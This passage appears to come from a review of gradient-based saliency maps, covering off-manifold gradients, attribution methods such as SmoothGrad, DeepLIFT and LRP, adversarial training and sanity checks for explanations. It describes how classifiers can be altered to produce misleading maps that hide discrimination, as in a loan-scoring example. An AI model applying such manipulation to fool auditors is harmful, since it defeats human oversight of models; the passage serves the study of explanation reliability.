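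Most image networks, including those that play Atari games, start with convolutional layers, which weakens the black-pixel case considerably. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The weights applied to the black pixel are also applied to the ball and paddles, so they do receive a training signal, and the black pixel's saliency comes from trained filters. Some arbitrariness can remain in a later fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each position, because the features near the black pixel may never vary during training. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks to future work.

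Their proof also assumes that the data form a flat subspace, which has the same normal directions at every input. Realistic frames of Pong do not form such a subspace. Brightening a single patch of empty background may be off-manifold when the ball is elsewhere, but the ball will cross that patch in other frames, so training updates the weights connected to it. The paper leaves open whether a similar result holds for curved manifolds.

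Accurate models can disagree about attributions even when they aren't specially constructed to do so. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) studied 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could give substantially different attributions. Models of the same type agreed strongly, but tree-based models agreed much less with linear ones. This supports the general point that predictions don't determine explanations, though it doesn't isolate normal directions as the cause.

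### Giving a network almost any map

If the data don't constrain the normal part of the gradient, someone could choose it deliberately. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that this is possible for any smooth classifier with bounded gradients whose data lie on a d-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional space. For any target map, there is another classifier with exactly the same outputs on the manifold and a gradient map that differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D.

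The proof uses coordinates in which the first d directions run along the manifold and the other D − d are normal to it. A lemma from differential geometry lets us extend a function from the manifold to the whole space while choosing its normal slopes. We set these slopes equal to the target, so they contribute no error. The d tangent components can't change. Rescaling a map doesn't change which pixels stand out, so we can keep all values between −0.5 and 0.5. Each tangent component then contributes a squared error of at most 1, and the mean over all D components is at most d/D. For Pong, with d = 4 and D = 7,056, this is less than 0.0006.

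Anders and colleagues proved the same bound for the gradient multiplied by the input and for ε-LRP in ReLU networks. For these methods, the target must be 0 wherever the input is 0, unless we shift the data first.

Their simplest illustration is a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The gradient shows the discrimination. If the bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, then 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. The bank can therefore add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and the map now makes the decision look almost entirely financial.

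Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help. For an applicant with a normalised income of 0.5, income contributes about 200.05 to the score and taxes contribute −200, so the chart shows two large bars that almost cancel. Together they add 0.05, the same as income did before, while gender still adds or subtracts 0.9.

The image experiments had to approximate this construction, because nobody can write down the manifold of photographs. Anders and colleagues started with ordinary classifiers for MNIST digits, FashionMNIST clothing and the small colour photographs of CIFAR10. They then trained a copy of each classifier to give the same outputs as the original while producing a saliency map in the shape of the number 42.

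The copies produced the 42 on both training and test images. The structural similarity between their maps and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The table gives the range over copies trained against four methods: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and LRP.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy of the altered copies | Mean squared change in output probabilities |
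|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% | 0.0011–0.0013 |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% | 0.00004–0.00015 |
| CIFAR10 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% | 0.0065–0.0093 |

The altered networks' outputs match the originals closely but not exactly. The match is weakest for CIFAR10, where accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, so some of the manipulation could have come from small changes in outputs on the data itself. But when Anders and colleagues kept only an estimated tangent part of each map, the maps from the original and altered networks looked similar again, which suggests that most of the 42 lay in normal directions.

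These results show that a good test score and a reassuring map don't prove a model is fair, but not that the map of an honestly trained network is arbitrary. Anders and colleagues go further, calling the normal components "essentially chosen at random" because training leaves them undetermined. That holds for the black pixel in a fully connected layer, but it doesn't follow in general, because convolution, weight decay and the starting weights all restrict the networks that training can reach.

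### Adding the same function to every logit

A classifier's logits can also all shift by the same amount without changing its probabilities, whether or not the input is on the data manifold. The softmax function computes each probability by dividing the exponential of its logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. For example, logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, and so do logits of 7 and 6.

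Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that we can add the same function of the input, q(x), to every logit without changing the classifier's probabilities for any input, realistic or not. But this adds ∇q(x) to the gradient of every logit. If q(x) is 100 times the brightness of a corner pixel, that pixel will dominate the Jacobian map of every class.

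*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this on VGG19, a network trained to classify photographs. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, but heatmaps computed from its probabilities did not change.

Unlike the line example, this one can also change the tangent part of a logit's gradient, because the logits change on realistic inputs. Explaining a probability, or the difference between two logits, removes the effect of q, which cancels in both. But a probability also depends on the scores of the other classes, which is why Simonyan and colleagues avoided it, and its gradient is very small when the network is confident. Srinivas and Fleuret make a similar point about the gradient of the training loss, and add that a tiny, rapid ripple can distort it. For example, a sine wave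 with an amplitude of 0.001 and a high enough frequency can add a slope of 10 while changing the loss by at most 0.001.

In game-playing agents, an actor that passes its logits through a softmax has this freedom, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged. On realistic frames, a deep Q-network's Q-values and a critic's value estimates do not have it, because training compares them with numerical targets.

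Logit gradients often outline recognisable objects, which is puzzling if they could be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits implicitly describe how likely different images are, and that gradients look sensible when this description resembles the real data. They trained some networks to improve the resemblance and another to worsen it, using CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then replaced the pixels each map ranked least important and measured how much accuracy remained. Maps from the improved networks did best, and those from the worsened network did worst. The improved networks' maps were even better than an ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels that the ordinary network could do without. Some of the structure in real gradients may therefore reflect the data rather than how the classifier tells classes apart.

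### An input that is irrelevant on the data

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a July 2026 preprint, adapts the line example to test several methods. Each model predicts the next value of a series from two earlier values, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ = δx₁ for a fixed δ. One model computes βx₂. Another computes βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁), which gives the same output on all the data because x₂ − δx₁ is always zero there.

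The paper requires models that agree on the data to receive the same attributions. It also requires an input to score 0 if it adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known. By that standard, x₁ should score 0 in both models. All the gradient methods gave it 0 in the first model. In the second, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave it 0.25 and integrated gradients gave it 0.20, because that model's derivative with respect to x₁ is −γδ everywhere, including on the data.

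The failure to treat the two models alike is clear, but the claim that x₁ is the irrelevant input is less certain. Since x₁ also determines x₂, the second input adds nothing once the first is known. Applied evenly, the paper's standard would give both inputs 0, even though the output varies with the data. When two inputs always move together, we can tell from the data that the pair matters, but not how much each input contributes.

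### How SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and LRP are exposed

Nearly all of the noise that SmoothGrad adds is normal to the manifold. For a Pong frame of 84 by 84 pixels, noise at 10 per cent of the brightness range moves the input a distance of about 0.1 × 84 = 8.4. The component along the four tangent directions has a length of only about 0.2. Moving a white ball of four pixels to a new place changes eight pixels by 1, a distance of √8 ≈ 2.8, so the noisy copy is about three times as far from the original as this other valid frame. Averaging the gradients can cancel normal slopes that change sign from copy to copy, but not a slope that stays the same. For g, it returns (11, −10) at any noise level.

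DeepLIFT's results depend on the reference. If we explain g at (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0), both points lie on the data line, and the contributions are 11 and −10. They add up to 1, the correct change in the score, as do f's contributions of 1 and 0. The split between the two inputs still comes from slopes away from the line, so a realistic reference does not solve the problem. An unrealistic reference, such as (0.5, 0), makes it worse because the totals also disagree. From there, the score rises by 0.5 for f and falls by 4.5 for g. Integrated gradients behave the same way here.

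Ancona and colleagues call the usual reference value of zero reasonable but arbitrary, because a valid pixel may have the same value that stands for "missing". The choice of reference can visibly change a map. *A-FMI* (2021) compared black, white and random references and found that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients highlighted different parts of the image depending on the reference. With a white reference, both gave more weight to the black background of one photograph than to the white dog in it.

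LRP needs no artificial input, but its results can still depend on slopes normal to the data. For g, ε-LRP equals the gradient multiplied by the input and also gives 11 and −10. The z-plus rule discards the negative contribution and gives 1 and 0, the same as for f. But it gives 0 and 1 for the function x₂, which also agrees with f on the data. The LRP maps that Anders and colleagues manipulated to show a 42 used the z-plus rule in every layer but the first.

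LRP also depends on how we encode the image. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that gave identical outputs for the same digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Plain gradients were the same for both. A version of LRP with an implicit zero reference gave different maps, as did integrated gradients with a zero reference, because 0 means black in one network and white in the other. Sarpong and Commey trace such failures to the choices built into each method and recommend that researchers report those choices with the map.

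### What the gradient gets right

A defender of gradients can accept every example so far and still deny that any of them reveals an error, because f and g are different functions. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ drops to 0.9, f still outputs 1 while g outputs 2. The gradients reflect this difference, and a method that gave both functions the same map would hide it. The on-data answer of (0.5, 0.5) also gives half the credit for f to a pixel that f never uses.

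The underdetermination argument concerns what we can infer from data, but someone who computes a gradient already has the network. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes this distinction for language models. It extends the argument of Anders and colleagues to show that observations of a model's ordinary behaviour can be compatible with any slope in a direction along which the data never vary. If the model is fixed and its weights are available, the gradient gives that slope.

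The altered loan model has a weight of −1,000 on taxes, so an error of 0.001 in the recorded taxes moves its score by 1, more than gender does. The bank's map hides the discrimination, but it correctly shows that the model has become dangerously sensitive to small errors in its records.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer, rely on the same sensitivity. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. Melamed and colleagues proved that in their setting a small change at right angles to the data can flip the classification, provided the unused dimensions far outnumber the hidden units. The same direction works for every input on the data subspace, though the size of the change varies. A saliency map confined to the manifold would leave out the gradients at right angles to the data, which are needed to judge whether a network is safe from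 tampering.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, showed that for very small random noise, the normal share of the gradient's squared length equals the share of the network's squared response that remains when we keep only the normal part of the noise. This share is 50 per cent for f and 220.5/221, or about 99.8 per cent, for g. So a gradient that points away from the data accurately indicates that the network reacts strongly to unrealistic changes.

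*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reaches a similar position in a debate about Shapley values, which divide credit among a model's input features by comparing its outputs with different sets of features present. One version evaluates the model on impossible inputs, and another can credit features the model never used. The paper argues that the first is appropriate for describing a particular model and the second for describing correlations in the data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) objects that testing a model on kinds of input it was not trained on is not a controlled study of what it depends on. This objection applies less to a gradient, which measures the slope at the real input and not the effect of large changes, than to methods that run the network on artificial inputs far from real ones.

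The defence works for claims about sensitivity but gives much less support to claims about what guides an agent's play in Pong. The emulator draws every frame, so unless someone tampers with the screen, the agent never sees a speckled background and its response to speckle never affects a move. A map made mostly of such responses would describe the network's function correctly but be nearly useless for understanding how the agent plays. How often this happens depends on how large the normal part of the gradient is in networks that nobody has manipulated. The theorems don't determine that size, so it has to be measured.

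## How far do the gradients of trained networks point away from real data?

In ordinary image classifiers, most of the gradient points away from the data, though usually somewhat less of it than expected by chance. The most direct measurements come from Bordt and colleagues, who had to build image datasets whose tangent directions they could calculate.

They found the tangent directions in two ways. For small digit images, they trained a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. They decoded random codes to create a dataset, MNIST32, and labeled it with a separate network. Each image has 1,024 pixels but comes from a code of only 10 numbers, so the decoder's derivatives with respect to those numbers give the exact tangent directions.

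Convincing photographs need much longer codes. Bordt and colleagues passed CIFAR10 images, handwritten letters and two kinds of medical image through an autoencoder and trained classifiers on the reconstructions. The results may differ for the original images, which contain fine detail that an autoencoder tends to lose.

### How much of the gradient lies along the data

Bordt and colleagues score a map by projecting it onto the tangent space and dividing the length of the projection by the length of the map. The score is 1 if the map lies entirely along the data and 0 if it is at right angles to the data. In the previous section's example of two functions that agree on a line, the gradient of f scores 0.71 and the gradient of g scores 0.05.

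A random direction also scores above 0, so the table includes it for comparison. The last column shows the ratio of the length of a map's normal part to the length of its tangent part, calculated from the average scores.

| Dataset | Map | Score | Normal length / tangent length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32 | random direction | 0.10 | 10 |
| MNIST32 | gradient | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| MNIST32 | gradient times input | 0.40 | 2.3 |
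| CIFAR10 | random direction | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR10 | gradient | 0.27 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR10 | gradient times input | 0.43 | 2.1 |

On MNIST32, the gradient scores three times as high as a random direction, but its normal part is about three times as long as its tangent part. On CIFAR10, where the scores are averages over the images in a user study, it scores only slightly better than chance. For chest X-rays, the paper gives a chance level of 0.20, but the dimensions it lists imply 0.35, so the advantage over chance may be smaller than it seems.

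The plain gradient had the lowest average score on nearly every dataset. Gradient times input scored highest on MNIST32 and CIFAR10, and SmoothGrad scored highest on the letters and both sets of medical images. Integrated gradients scored higher than the plain gradient on every dataset. The paper is inconsistent about whether SmoothGrad scored higher than the plain gradient on MNIST32.

Multiplying by the input may raise the score mainly because it sets the map to 0 on the black background. Realistic changes to a digit happen mostly at its strokes, so zeroing the background removes many components normal to the data manifold, whatever the network has learned.

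The number of pixels also affects the score. When Bordt and colleagues enlarged the MNIST32 digits to 256 by 256 pixels, every method's score fell, even though the images still had 10 underlying dimensions. The chance level for these images is 0.012, compared with about 0.024 in the earlier estimate for Pong.

### What people see and what the network responds to

The tangent part of a map usually looks much better than the normal part. For a handwritten 3, the tangent part gave negative scores to the places where extra strokes would turn it into an 8, while the normal part was a scatter of unrelated spots. Bordt and colleagues asked people which of the two parts looked more structured, without telling them anything about saliency maps. Participants chose the tangent part in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the normal part. When comparing two complete maps of the same digit, they preferred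 the one with the higher tangent score by 315 to 143.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives evidence about what a network responds to. It took adversarial changes made by small steps along the gradient and split each one into a part tangent to the image manifold and a part normal to it. For an 8 reclassified as a 2, the tangent part darkened the strokes that close the loops of the 8. For a plane reclassified as a ship, it turned the grass blue like the sea. But in all the examples shown, the tangent part alone barely changed the logits, while the normal part alone almost changed the answer.

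The tangent part was also smaller, which explains some of the difference. Even so, someone who saw only this readable part would miss nearly everything that made the attack work.

### High accuracy does not guarantee alignment

Bordt and colleagues proved that a classifier can have perfect test accuracy while about half of its gradients are at right angles to the data. Their construction works in any number of dimensions above one. In two dimensions, the data lie on the outline of a square, with the left half in one class, the right half in the other, and a small gap between them. A classifier that uses only the horizontal coordinate is always correct, and its gradient is horizontal everywhere. The gradient therefore runs along the top and bottom sides but is at right angles to the left and right sides.

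This example also casts doubt on using alignment to judge maps. Bordt and colleagues propose that a map must be aligned with the data to count as an explanation. But on the left and right sides of the square, the misaligned gradient correctly identifies the only coordinate the classifier uses. A map confined to the tangent direction would be blank there, because no small realistic change affects the score. Moving to the opposite side would change the class, but the tangent direction only describes small changes around a point.

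### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training alters each training image, within a set limit, to maximize the network's error, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that ordinary training leaves the boundary between classes tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary. If adversarial training removes this tilt, the gradient should lie closer to the data.

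Bordt and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the gradient's average score on all four datasets where they compared it with ordinary training. On MNIST32, the score rose from 0.31 to 0.68, though even at 0.68 the normal part of the gradient is slightly longer than the tangent part. During ordinary training, the score started at chance, rose quickly in the early steps, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely, a decline that did not occur with adversarial training.

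Srinivas and colleagues explain the improvement through off-manifold robustness, which means that a network's output changes less when the input moves perpendicular to the data manifold than when it moves along it. For very small noise, the theorem described earlier shows that this is equivalent to the gradient lying mostly along the manifold. For larger noise, the result depends on how curved the manifold is, because a long step perpendicular to one part of it may land on another part.

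Robust training methods reduce the normal part of the gradient more, even though they usually discourage sensitivity in every direction equally. To see why, Srinivas and colleagues consider a penalty on the gradient's squared length, which is the sum of a tangent term and a normal term. Training can shrink the normal term without doing worse on the training data, whereas shrinking the tangent term makes it harder for the network to tell the classes apart. In the line example, such a penalty would push the gradient of g from (11, −10) towards (0.5, 0.5).

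They tested this on CIFAR10 by training networks with different methods and strengths of regularisation, then measuring how much tangent and normal noise of a fixed size changed the outputs. With little or no regularisation, normal noise changed the outputs more than tangent noise did. Stronger regularisation steadily reduced the effect of normal noise, while the effect of tangent noise stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, the effect of tangent noise also fell, and accuracy fell steeply with it.

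The result for weakly regularised networks is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR10 scores above. If a network's gradient is better aligned with the tangent space than chance, its output should change more under tangent noise than under normal noise of the same length. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different networks, and Srinivas and colleagues measured changes in probabilities under noise of finite size instead of the slope of a logit. But it is unclear whether the gradients of ordinary CIFAR10 classifiers are generally better aligned than chance.

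### Realistic changes that don't matter

A change to an image can be realistic but irrelevant to the task. If cats and dogs appear against the same variety of backgrounds, changing the background produces another realistic photograph but gives no information about which animal it shows. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of the image the signal and the uninformative part the distractor. The signal manifold contains only realistic variation in the signal.

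Srinivas and colleagues proved that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one computed from the true probability of every image in each class, lie on the signal manifold. The data alone don't define this classifier away from the data manifold, so the proof assumes that noise is added to the data, which gives every possible image some probability.

To compare signal and distractor, they added a distractor, the letter "A", to MNIST digits and put noise on either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to it. Not every task has a clear division between signal and distractor. Ordinary digit images have no distractor, and in large, varied photo collections the background may help identify the class.

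### Do large gradients mark the pixels that matter?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class than pixels with small ones. They ranked the pixels of each image by gradient size and made two new datasets, one that kept only the top k per cent of pixels and one that kept only the bottom k per cent, with the remaining pixels set to 0. They then trained a new network on each dataset and compared the accuracies.

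For ordinary residual networks, a common type of deep image classifier, the bottom-ranked pixels did better whenever k was below 40 per cent, both on CIFAR10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The gradients of simpler, fully connected networks passed the test on photographs of house numbers but did no better than a random ranking in most settings for FashionMNIST. Adversarially trained networks passed on all four datasets.

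The new networks may use different pixels from the original one, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset in which they knew where the information was. Each BlockMNIST image stacks two blocks in random order, one containing a 0 or a 1 and the other a fixed pattern of lines. Only the digit determines the class. Ordinary networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blacking out the pattern left almost all of their predictions unchanged. Their gradients still highlighted the pattern as well as the digit, while the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

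When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit too. They concluded that a gradient can mark places where useful information appears in other images, which they call *feature leakage*. They proved a version of this for a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, the informative block can appear in any of the first d/2 positions, and the other d/2 contain only noise. The gradient has the same size at each of the first d/2 positions, whichever one holds the information in the current image, and is zero at the rest.

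The map is wrong about what determined the network's answer for this image, because blacking out the pattern makes almost no difference to that answer. But it correctly shows what the network is sensitive to, since the network must be able to respond to a digit in either place. The ball detector described at the start was also sensitive to places where the ball could be but wasn't, and an agent that detects a ball may well be too.

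### Getting a cleaner map by changing the network

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that much of the speckle in gradient maps comes from the function the network computes, not from noise. ReLU networks can change their output sharply and sometimes rely on single pixels, so a grainy map may be accurate. Smoothing the map then gives a simpler picture of a different function.

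The study measured graininess by a map's average spatial frequency, which is higher when the map varies over shorter distances. In a convolutional network trained on ten ImageNet classes, the plain gradient scored 0.390 and SmoothGrad scored 0.286. The study uses the difference, 0.104, to estimate how far SmoothGrad departs from the original network. It also trained a network with rounded ReLUs, which have no sharp corner. The plain gradient of that network scored 0.202, making it less grainy than the SmoothGrad map of the original network.

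The estimate of the departure compares only how grainy the maps are. DeepLIFT and LRP differed from the plain gradient by just 0.005, but two equally grainy maps can highlight entirely different pixels. The plain gradient gets a perfect score by definition. The rounded network's map accurately describes only the rounded network, so it can't show what the original network was doing.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary training with adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The table shows the results for plain gradients on CIFAR10. Sparsity is higher when the map concentrates on fewer pixels. Output instability is higher when the map changes more for a given change in the logits. The removal score is higher when deleting top-ranked pixels reduces accuracy more.

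| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Output instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Removal score | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Adversarial training made the maps sharper but less stable by this measure. The same happened on FashionMNIST, where instability rose from 11.03 to 13.12. Blurring reduced it to 11.77 there but hardly helped on CIFAR10. Even with blurring, instability on both datasets stayed higher than with ordinary training.

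The maps from adversarially trained networks were nevertheless more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the input and compared the maps directly. The two findings are compatible because output instability divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. A network whose logits barely change can therefore score worse even if its map changes no more than before.

People preferred the sharper maps. In a study with 65 graduate students, the average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision rose from 2.08 out of 5 for ordinary networks to 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with blurring. The evidence that the maps also became more faithful is much weaker, since adversarial training alone changed the removal score of plain gradients by at most 0.03 on any of the three datasets.

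### Why better alignment isn't the same as faithfulness

Bordt and colleagues regard alignment as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. They point out that a random tangent direction gets a perfect alignment score of 1 and looks structured, although it has no connection to the classifier.

They also ranked the pixels of MNIST32, without using the classifier, by how closely a change to each pixel alone follows the tangent space. When they removed pixels and retrained the network, this ranking identified informative pixels better than any of the saliency methods. A map can therefore do well on such a test by reflecting the structure of the data, even if it doesn't show what the network uses.

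The alignment of real gradients may come partly from the same source. Networks that Bordt and colleagues trained on random labels still learned something about the shape of the data. Srinivas and Fleuret had linked well-structured gradients to an implicit description of which images are likely. Bordt and colleagues proved that if this description matches data spread evenly in a thin band around a manifold, the gradient must lie in the tangent space. So a saliency map that cleanly outlines a digit could reflect what digits look like more than how the network tells them apart.

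Adversarial training changes what a network responds to, so a cleaner gradient from a robust network can be faithful to that network. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on this, using robust networks to find realistic changes that alter a classification. But if the deployed network was trained normally, the robust network's saliency map may omit sensitivities that the deployed network has.

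### Game-playing agents

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of a game-playing agent's gradient lies in the tangent space. The classifier results make Greydanus and colleagues' claim about off-manifold gradients plausible for Atari agents, but they don't show how large the effect is in those agents.

Such a measurement should be possible. *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2023) argues that Atari frames have a low-dimensional structure, narrowed further because an agent can reach only some arrangements of the objects. An experimenter could move one object at a time in the emulator and use the differences between frames to approximate the tangent directions, without training an autoencoder.

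The nearest existing work, *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022), retrains a policy so that its gradient maps imitate its perturbation-based maps, while keeping its performance on the task. The new policy's gradients are more readable, but they describe that policy rather than the original, and their resemblance to perturbation maps doesn't show how closely they follow realistic changes in the game.

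## How is faithfulness tested, and can the tests be trusted?

Researchers test the faithfulness of saliency maps indirectly, in two main ways. They change the network and see whether the map changes too, or they remove the pixels the map ranks highest and see whether the network's output changes. Both tests come from work on image classifiers, and researchers have since applied them to Atari agents.

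### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, can look strikingly like a saliency map. An edge detector has no access to the network, so its output can't explain what the network does. To catch saliency methods that do little more than detect edges, they proposed the parameter-randomisation test, which replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. If a method's map stays much the same, it can't show what the network learned.

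The experimenter draws a map for the trained network, gives the output layer new random weights, and draws the map again. The experimenter then randomises the next layer down as well, redraws the map, and continues until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. In a second version, the experimenter randomises a single layer and leaves the rest as trained. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by the rank order of their pixels and by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical.

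Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially and passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value still resembled the original. But when the signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input, and the input's structure still dominated the product when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers. Saliency maps for Atari agents usually show absolute values, which hides the change of sign.

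They also trained networks on shuffled labels until each had memorised more than 95 per cent of its training set. Such a network can only guess on new images. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps from these networks differed greatly from those of normally trained ones, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit's strokes.

Even a plain gradient can trace edges without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. Each pixel falls under the filter at nine positions, and its gradient is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is on. In a flat region, the ReLU is in the same state at all nine positions, so the gradient is constant. It varies only near an edge. Even with random weights, this network's gradient would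 outline the ball and paddles in a frame of Pong.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why guided backpropagation fails. A tiny network can show the mechanism. It applies four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), to a patch of two pixels. Each filter has two copies, one with an output weight of +1 and the other with −1. The copies cancel, so the network outputs 0 for every patch.

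Suppose the first pixel is white and the second is black, so the patch is (1, 0). The active filters are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The plain gradient adds each filter once and subtracts it once, which gives (0, 0), the correct answer for a network whose output never changes. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signals and keeps (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which reproduces the white pixel. For the patch (0, 1), it gives (0, 2).

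Nie and colleagues proved a general version for a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. A filter is active only if it points at least partly in the direction of the patch. In an average over many active filters, the components in other directions cancel and the patch remains. Guided backpropagation computes such an average because it lets only positive signals through. The plain gradient weights the filters by positive and negative numbers that average to zero, so the result is noise. As the number of filters grows, the guided map approaches the image itself, whichever class is being explained.

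This works with a realistic number of filters only if the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 colour pixels keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters redrew a cat better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

Training only partly changes the result. The early layers of VGG-16, a trained photograph classifier, respond to patches that contain edges and ignore many others, so the guided map shows the image with some of the background missing, which makes it look more like an explanation. But the map hardly changed when Nie and colleagues computed it for a different class, or when they gave the final dense layers random weights. When a small adversarial change to a panda image made the network label it a "busby", the gradient map changed considerably but the guided map stayed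 almost the same. Guided backpropagation therefore shows something about what the early layers respond to, but very little about how the network chooses between classes. Its use on game-playing agents is disputed for related reasons.

### Why several LRP rules ignore the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same symptom in most of the methods that alter the backward pass, including several forms of LRP. They also corrected a bug in the earlier experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, which had kept guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug fixed, the maps changed when the early layers were random but still stayed the same when only the last layer was.

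The z-plus rule can produce nearly identical maps for opposite decisions because it repeatedly shares out positive amounts of relevance. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40 per cent to the other one. The two units in the starting layer could stand for opposite decisions. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the split is 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 to 0.48 after two, and 0.504 to 0.496 after three. If it all starts at the second unit, the split after three layers is 0.496 to 0.504.

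The z-plus rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layer, which decides the class, can then change only the map's scale or sign, and normalising the map for display removes the scale.

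They measured the convergence by starting the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and computing the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Most altered methods reached at least 0.99 on VGG-16 and on ResNet-50, a deeper network. With the z-plus rule, the median similarity was within a millionth of 1 on a network of only six layers, so the same convergence may occur in the small networks common in Atari agents. On VGG-16, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph were practically indistinguishable.

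When Sixt and colleagues explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one, the converging methods produced nearly the same maps for both, with an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. Basic LRP did not converge, as expected from a method nearly equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. DeepLIFT was the only altered method in their tests that passed, because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT and the methods built on true gradients respond to random weights, though the results depended on how the weights were randomised.

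People who use LRP often apply the basic rule in the final dense layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this combination made whole regions of the map brighten or dim depending on the class, but the fine detail inside each region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, it did not solve the problem. A claim that LRP passes or fails is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rules and the network.

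*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) takes a more charitable view. It argues that maps from methods that alter backpropagation represent the input information used in a decision, rather than a score for each input. On that view, the maps may still show what passes through the network, but it would still be wrong to read brightness as importance for one class.

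### What passing the test proves

A failure doesn't always mean that the method is bad. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the digit is the only thing in an ordinary digit image, so a random network's map may highlight it, just as a trained network's map should. The two maps would then be similar even if the saliency method worked perfectly.

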